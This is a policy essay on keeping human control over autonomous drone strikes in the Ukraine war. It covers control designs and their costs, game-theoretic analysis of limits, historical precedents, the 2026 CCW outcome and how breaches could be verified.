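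The difficulty of recognising surrender is a good reason for the distinction. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux cites, doubts that robots can reliably tell when soldiers on foot are surrendering. He thinks robots could more plausibly recognise surrender in other kinds of warfare, where the conventions for it are clearer, and accepts that they may not need to in roles where surrender almost never happens.

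A rule about target types needs no link and no operator during the attack, provided the software can recognise the types. On the Ukrainian front, though, a rule that allows attacks only on armour excludes a growing share of the targets. Andrii Hrytseniuk, head of the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, Brave1, told The Washington Post (*Ukraine turns war into a video game*, 2026) that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and relied increasingly on small infantry groups. Weapons limited to armour will find little to attack there, and people will have to choose nearly all the other targets one at a time.

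Limiting a weapon to armoured vehicles reduces the chance of mistaking a civilian for a soldier, but it doesn't spare people, since most of those vehicles have crews.

### Test and certify before issue

ARI would require software to be certified before the Pentagon signs a contract. The maker would have to supply a "model card", a standard document that lists the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system works, its known failures, and the uses for which it is not certified. Those conditions can include location. ARI reports that when Russia invaded Ukraine, the American Maven software had been trained mainly on images from the Middle East and needed new satellite pictures before it was useful in Ukraine.

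Certification works without a link and takes no operators from the front, but frequent software updates make it expensive. The 300 error-free strikes needed to show an error rate below 1 percent would cost $246,000 at $820 each. Over 10,000 sorties, that cost comes to about $55 per hit. If the maker changes the recognition software after 1,000 sorties and the tests start again, the cost rises to almost $550 per hit. An army could test minor updates on recorded footage and save live trials for larger changes.

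Testing also needs funding. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon's testing office check that autonomous weapons work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The House version of the bill is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

### Records and review after strikes

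Rules are hard to enforce without records. One expert warned in Small Wars Journal (2026) that the Senate's provisions might preserve only the appearance of human control without ways to hold people accountable.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) recommends logging the software version, the rules it triggered, any human intervention and the outcome. For an advance authorisation, the log should also include the limits and the reconnaissance picture behind them. To make tampering detectable, the software can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, all the codes that follow no longer match. If the unit sends its latest code to an outside office every day, it cannot secretly rewrite the whole log. This costs very little, but it only shows whether an entry was changed later, not whether it was true.

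The outcome is the hardest part to record. Deveraux accepts that a weapon with no link may strike without anyone knowing, and proposes reconnaissance flights to check. At $100 a sortie, the flights would add about $220 to the cost of each hit.

### What Ukraine's points scheme rewards

Ukraine's points scheme already requires a team to review thousands of strikes a day and sort them into "hit" and "destroyed", according to a team member quoted in the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, The Washington Post reports. More than 400 units take part and have used points to order more than 500,000 drones, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*.

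Such a review would need only a small staff. Ukraine counted about 150,000 verified targets in March 2026. Checking that many in a month, at five minutes each, would take around 50 people working eight hours a day.

But the reviewers check whether a strike succeeded, and a successful strike can still be unlawful. The Washington Post describes a video from April in which a Russian soldier sees the drone, throws up his hands and starts to run before the picture cuts out. A second drone then films his body. The brigade submitted the footage for points. The newspaper could not independently verify the footage, which leaves unclear whether he was trying to surrender. A legal reviewer should examine strikes like this one, using the video the government already has.

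The points also affect what units choose to attack. Destroying a tank once earned 40 points and killing a soldier six, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of *Politico*'s reporting. By August 2025 a tank was worth eight points and a drone pilot 25, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, and The Washington Post gives 12 for an infantryman later that year. A tank therefore fell from being worth nearly seven soldiers to less than one. The current values are classified. Capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one, the BBC reports, which gives units a reason to accept surrenders.

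The demand for video may unintentionally discourage units from letting machines select targets, because a drone without a link needs another aircraft to film its strike. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence has also promised more points for innovative uses of technology, which could have the opposite effect.

Brave1 runs the market where units spend their points and, according to UNITED24 Media, also verifies the hits. A separate office should judge whether strikes were lawful, using a random sample of all sorties and not just the successes that units submit. Units could lose points for unlawful strikes and earn some for attacks they called off for a good reason. Units should be penalized more for losing a record than for honestly recording a mistake, or records of mistakes will go missing.

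### Which design suits which setting

The costs in the table are additions to the baseline of $1,820 per hit.

| Design | Works without a link? | Works at high tempo? | Works with few operators? | Added cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every strike | Only if the link lasts until the choice | Only if people can choose targets early | No | $220 less by radio with a good link; $620 more by cable |
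| Supervision with a veto | No; attacks go ahead | Poorly | Yes, but review becomes thin | None by radio; $890 by cable |
| Five-second minimum | No; needs a waiver | Only with enough operators | No | About $7 on top of approval |
| Advance authorisation with tight limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | About $620, plus planning |
| Stricter rules for attacks on people | Yes, if the software recognises the types | Yes | No; operators must choose human targets | The cost of approving those strikes |
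| Testing and certification | Yes | Yes | Yes | $55 if it covers 10,000 sorties |
| Records and review | Partly; the outcome needs another drone | Yes, because review comes later | Yes, but needs reviewers | Little for logs; $220 to inspect every strike |

On the front line, people should choose each target, using a radio link with terminal guidance where jamming is light and a cable link where it is heavy. Where neither radio nor cable reaches and no satellite link works, commanders can authorise strikes on armoured vehicles in advance, with certified software and limits like those in the worked example. This authorisation should never cover people on foot. Reviewers should check a random sample of the strikes where people chose the target and every strike where software did.

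In a city, a person should approve every strike over a link that lasts until the final seconds, and a second source should confirm the target. A five-second minimum is too short there. ARI's proposal would let commanders set a longer one where there are many civilians, and 20 or 30 seconds would have little downside. A drone that loses its link before the person decides should not attack, and reviewers should examine every strike. If these requirements make the number of hits the army needs too expensive, it should use other weapons or make fewer attacks, because advance authorisation cannot account for how quickly a crowded street changes.

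In air defence, operators should choose targets from radar tracks while the drones are still far away, and keep a veto until impact. If crews have more tracks than they can handle, or the link fails, an advance authorisation can allow the system to engage uncrewed aircraft in a set block of airspace. The authorisation should exclude friendly aircraft corridors, and lapse when the raid ends or a crewed aircraft enters the block. A five-second minimum makes sense when operators first choose targets, but not in the last moments of an interception.

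## Check whether limits hold when the enemy drops them

An army can set tight limits on area, time and target type and still abandon them a month later because the enemy has none. Whether a limit lasts depends on what each side would gain by dropping it, how much harm its own errors would then do, and how the other side could respond.

### A game between two armies

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Two rival states each choose whether to limit the weapons or speed up deployment. Each does best by speeding up while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. Both therefore speed up, although both would be better off if both limited the weapons.

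An AI model wrote that scenario to fit the game, so it is an illustration and not evidence that real armies face a prisoner's dilemma. The same model judged that risks involving several parties could fit about three different games on average. To find out which game an army is in, an assessor needs three quantities:

- g, the military gain from letting software choose targets, which is the control penalty the army no longer pays
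- e, what the software's errors cost the army that uses it, including lost aid
- h, what an army loses when its enemy lets software choose

The table shows one side's result, with mutual restraint set at zero. The other side faces the same choices, and the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Both keep human choice | Only the enemy keeps it | Only we keep it | Neither keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
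| General formula | 0 | g − e | −h | g − e − h |
| Heavy jamming (g = 6, e = 2, h = 8) | 0 | 4 | −8 | −4 |
| Light jamming (g = 1, e = 2, h = 3) | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
| Heavy jamming, and allies punish whoever drops control first (e = 7, then 2) | 0 | −1 | −8 | −4 |
| Air defence against uncrewed drones (g = 10, e = 1, h = 5) | 0 | 9 | −5 | 4 |

Only the first numerical row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by dropping control, whatever the enemy does, yet when both drop it, each ends up at −4 instead of 0. This happens whenever g − e is positive but smaller than h.

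Under light jamming, g is smaller than e, and an army does better by keeping human choice even if the enemy has dropped it. Copying the enemy would raise the army's loss from 3 to 4.

When allies punish the first side to drop human control, neither side wants to go first, but each would follow the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both sides can keep the limit if each can see that the other is keeping it. In the air-defence row, both sides gain more by protecting their own cities than they lose when the enemy does the same, so neither has reason to want the limit.

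The same army can face different games in different sectors. In the running example, where radio works, a hit on a human-chosen target costs $220 less than a hit on a machine-chosen one, so g is negative. Where the army needs 20 kilometres of cable, g is $620 per hit, so the choice depends on the size of e.

An enemy that drops human control can still force the army to do the same by raising the number of hits the army needs. Suppose every hit requires cable. With $10 million a month, the army can pay for about 4,100 hits if humans choose the targets, or 5,500 if machines do. If the enemy's change raises the army's requirement from 4,000 hits to 5,000, the army can no longer afford enough hits with humans choosing the targets. If the requirement rises to 6,000, the army can't afford enough even with machine selection, so dropping human control would not save its position.

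The threat of a response can keep a limit in place even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one side secretly breaks the limit under heavy jamming, and the other finds out after k months and does the same. The first side gains 4 a month until the other responds and loses 4 a month afterwards. Over a war of m months, breaking the limit leaves the first side better off only if m is less than 2k. Quick detection therefore helps keep the limit in place, but the threat of a response in the fourth month won't deter a government that expects to lose the war within three.

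### Submarines, gas and landmines

Under the London Protocol of 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. To obey, the submarine had to surface and give up surprise, and a single hit from a merchant ship's gun could leave it unable to dive.

Breaches were usually easy to see because ships sank and survivors described the attacks, though Germany denied sinking the liner Athenia, which a German submarine had torpedoed on the first day of Britain's war. Retaliating was also easy, but it made the limits collapse faster. Britain armed its merchant ships and had them report submarines by radio, and Germany used this to justify attacks without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg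 judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol but, citing British and American practice, did not base his sentence on those violations.

The First World War shows how a third party can maintain a limit for a while. Germany restricted its submarines in 1916 because it feared bringing the United States into the war. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff then calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. Germany lifted the restrictions in February 1917, and the United States declared war in April. German submarines exceeded the target in April, but Britain adopted convoys and fought on. Holtzendorff had overestimated g, and Germany incurred the full e.

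The rule against gas held much better. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited using gas in war, although many parties reserved the right to reply in kind. The main armies in Europe refrained from using gas against each other on the battlefield throughout the Second World War. They gave up little military advantage by doing so, because soldiers had masks, the wind was unreliable and contaminated ground would have slowed the attacker's own troops. A large gas attack would have been obvious within hours, and both sides had the gas and the bombers to retaliate against cities. When Winston Churchill asked in July 1944 for a cold-blooded assessment of using gas against Germany, British military planners advised against it.

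Conscience does not explain this restraint, since the German government was murdering huge numbers of people with gas in extermination camps. Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which could not retaliate with gas.

The landmine case is the closest to Ukraine's position. Members of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland notified the UN that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia. For a small army with a long border, the ban ruled out a cheap way to slow an invasion. Breaches would have been visible, because mines stay in the ground and deminers find them. But the treaty gave members no way to retaliate against Russia, which was not bound by it and had nothing to lose under it.

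Those five governments left openly and in peacetime because they expected the rule to put them at too great a disadvantage in a war, before experience had shown whether it would. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Unlike many arms agreements, the treaty keeps a member bound until the war ends if it is at war when its six months' notice runs out. Ukraine therefore could not leave in the same way, and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no clause for suspension.

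A rule that humans must choose targets resembles the gas rule when communication links work, because armies give up little by following it and both sides could respond to a breach. When no link works, it is more like the submarine rule, because following it means giving up many attacks. A limit that treats both conditions the same is likely to fail first where links don't work, and armies may then ignore it even where they do.

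### Ukraine's rule and its missing framework

Reporting on Ukraine's rules seems contradictory. In one article, UNITED24 Media reports that the Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, but also that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons.

Both statements can be true. The first describes a requirement for one stage of an attack, which Ukraine appears to have. It appears to lack a much broader framework that would settle what counts as verification, which weapons need approval, what they must do when the link fails and who may grant exceptions.

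*The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026), guidelines for Ukraine's forces from the Swiss humanitarian organisation Geneva Call, provides the best support for this reading. It refers to a "lack of clear regulations" on how the armed forces may use unmanned systems, though it cites a 2017 ministry order on applying humanitarian law and an official 2024 doctrine on unmanned systems. Ukrainian soldiers therefore have binding rules about whom they may attack, but apparently no detailed rules about how much of that decision they may leave to software.

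Small Wars Journal instead describes the ministry's requirement as a ban on using AI in the final stage of an interception. That cannot be literally right, because Ukraine openly uses software to steer interceptors in that stage. The requirement must be about the decision to attack rather than the steering.

Officials describe the same policy in general terms. Euromaidan Press reports that Danylo Tsvok, who heads the ministry's Defense AI Center, has denied that the country is developing fully autonomous weapons and said that people still make the last decision. This appears to conflict with the former defence minister's account of test strikes in Crimea by a drone that chose its own targets. Either the prohibition has an exception for tests, or it covers less than officials suggest, or the ministry did not follow it. No text of the rule seems to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which.

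Geneva Call's guidelines show what a fuller framework could contain. They would require meaningful human control over both the selection of a target and the moment of attack. An autonomous system that lost its link would have to return, shut down or neutralise itself rather than search for a target. Units would log every mission and, where feasible, confirm each target from two independent sources. One weakness is that the accompanying checklist lets a superior commander authorise a launch even if the crew has not confirmed every item. The guidelines are also just recommendations, and there is no sign that the ministry has made them binding.

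Part of Ukraine's restraint comes from self-interest. In an interview with GZERO Media, one speaker describes human confirmation as more of a safety measure than an ethical one. Recognition software had classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but those who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. The speaker also says that Ukraine will not stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons. In the game's terms, Ukraine keeps human choice for now because e is high, and is preparing for better software to lower it.

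Ukraine's statements abroad add little detail. In a submission on military AI, Ukraine warned the UN about an arms race leading to fully autonomous weapons, loss of human control through excessive reliance on AI, and civilian deaths from flawed target identification. The submission mentions no national rule that would prevent these things.

### Russian practice

Russian diplomats have long argued at the UN that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise control. Investigators have recovered Russian V2U and Molniya drones from the battlefield that lacked the equipment an operator would need to control them.

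Russian commanders therefore permit at least some attacks that nobody can supervise in flight. Pilots still fly most of Russia's short-range drones, so these attacks don't show that it has dropped human choice in general. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that even activists who want a ban say armies have used drones that strike independently only in select instances. Ukraine's present situation is closer to facing an enemy that sometimes breaks the limit than one that has abandoned it, which weakens the case for copying Russia.

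### What the UN conference decided in November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. Their review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Another proposal would have given negotiators until 2028. By midweek, campaigners counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

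*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the wire services confirm the outcome. At about two in the morning on the last night, the draft no longer promised a treaty but still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

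The conference agreed to draw up an instrument by consensus over the next two years, but did not settle whether it will be binding or what it will contain. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law already forbids and which ones states can regulate. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". The agreement changes nothing for commanders in Ukraine or Russia until 2028 at the earliest, and either Moscow or Washington can block a stronger text then.

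Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it outside the CCW, as governments did with the Mine Ban Treaty after giving up on consensus there. But a treaty without Russia would bind any of its neighbours that joined to limits Russia had not accepted. Five of them left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 to get out of that position. A new treaty might still raise e by making allies and arms suppliers less willing to tolerate machine selection, which could matter a great deal to a country that depends on them.

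Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the debate has become stuck on whether to have a binding treaty at all. This criticism is fair because a limit's content affects its chances of surviving a war at least as much as its legal form does.

### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has the most specific proposals. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes adding two rules to a draft prepared by government experts. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict all other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

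The second restriction deals with information going out of date. A civilian bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target, but it becomes a civilian object again once they get off. A tank's status does not change like this, so an approval given an hour earlier is more likely to still be right. The restriction would exclude the vans and pickup trucks that both armies use near the front.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon used against people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It adds that police forces, criminals and armed groups could acquire such weapons. An earlier position paper, ICRC (2021), also proposed requiring human supervision of autonomous weapons and limiting the duration, area and scale of their use and the situations in which armies may use them.

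In August, the ICRC praised the experts' draft as a strong enough basis for negotiations. In September, according to Løvold, the expert group adopted a heavily weakened version. Three days after the November conference, ICRC president Spoljaric repeated the organisation's position at the UN Security Council, arguing that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond the limits of human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

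### The argument from survival

Many people in and around Ukraine's defence industry think that a country fighting for its existence cannot accept limits its enemy rejects. Andrew Hoskins, the Edinburgh professor who calls human oversight an illusion, expects that international law will always conflict to some extent with the needs of a country facing an existential threat. After leaving the defence ministry, Mykhailo Fedorov said that only armies with cheap, intelligent, mass-produced weapons will survive, and that the next stage will be systems that attack targets independently (NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*).

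The argument has some legal and philosophical support. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would always be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The philosopher Michael Walzer has argued that a "supreme emergency" can justify breaking even the rule against attacking civilians, but only if the danger is both imminent and of an extreme kind, as he thought it was for Britain early in the Second World War.

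Neither source supports a general exemption. The court was considering one type of weapon but held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons. Walzer's exception lasts only as long as the emergency, and an army that adopts machine target selection to save money on cable has no obvious date for giving it up.

The argument also depends on machine selection making the difference between survival and defeat. In the running example, that holds only if every hit requires cable and the army needs about 4,100 to 5,500 hits a month. In quieter sectors, dropping human choice would cost the army money. A country fighting for survival also has strong reasons not to shoot its own soldiers or lose its allies. The survival argument is strongest in air defence, but limits there can allow automatic fire at uncrewed aircraft and not at people.

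An army should decide in advance which limits it will keep whatever the enemy does. These should include the bans on machine attacks against people and on machine selection of targets in towns, because they protect civilians and surrendering soldiers, to whom the army owes duties however the enemy behaves. Limits on search areas and times for armoured vehicles can be more flexible. Commanders who need to loosen them should do so for one sector and a fixed period, on evidence that targets are escaping, and not merely because Russia has loosened its own.

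### What an enemy can verify

The threat of a response deters breaches only if each side can detect them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear arms control relies on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. AI systems have no equivalent, because methods for reading what a neural network has learned are not yet good enough to convince experts on both sides.

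Fallback settings are especially hard to inspect. Two drones that look identical can run different software, and a crew can change the setting after an inspector has left. Besides, neither army would let the other examine its weapons during the war.

Battlefield evidence is better but easy to misread. A drone that transmits nothing may be choosing its own target, but it may also be flying to preset coordinates or taking commands through a cable. If it has no antenna, nobody controlled it by radio, though a person may still have chosen its target before launch. Finding an antenna shows only that someone could have controlled the drone. To conclude that a drone chose its own target, investigators need several signs together, such as no antenna, no cable spool and recognition software on a recovered computer.

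Large-scale breaches are much easier to detect than small ones. Suppose investigators recover one self-targeting drone in a hundred in good enough condition to examine. If an army launches 30 a day, investigators will recover about nine in a month. If it launches ten in a single test, there is a 90 percent chance that they will recover none. Detection would therefore be quick enough to deter routine use, but not small tests.

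| Limit | Evidence available to outsiders | How well they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range attack drones must carry a link | Antennas, terminals and cable spools in wreckage | Well, though a link does not prove that anyone used it |
| No machine selection in towns | The location and equipment of crashed drones | Fairly well where investigators can reach the site |
| Maximum search time | Battery or fuel capacity | Only as an upper bound |
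| Machine selection only of objects that are military by nature | Objects hit, and software on recovered computers | Partly; encryption would leave only the pattern of strikes |
| No machine selection of people | Victims, and software on recovered computers | Partly, because a piloted drone causes the same injuries |
| Abort or return when the link fails | Tests on captured drones | Poorly, because the next drone may have another setting |
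| A person approves each strike | The army's own logs | Not by the enemy |

The first limit in the table covers only short-range drones because both armies fly long-range drones to fixed coordinates without a link, and neither would accept a ban on them. That exception leaves the Zaporizhzhia problem unsolved, since a camera that helps a drone navigate to a petrol station can also help it choose what to hit there. To tell whether it did, investigators would have to examine the software, which the attacker can encrypt.

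The most promising limit between enemies is a ban on short-range attack drones operating in or near towns without a link to an operator. A breach would leave physical evidence where investigators can often reach it, and armies would give up little because piloted drones already do most of this work. Checking the other limits requires access to the army's records. Ukraine will not give Russia that access, but allies who pay for the drones could ask for it. They could cut the link to a random sample of drones, watch what each one does, and compare the results with the logs.
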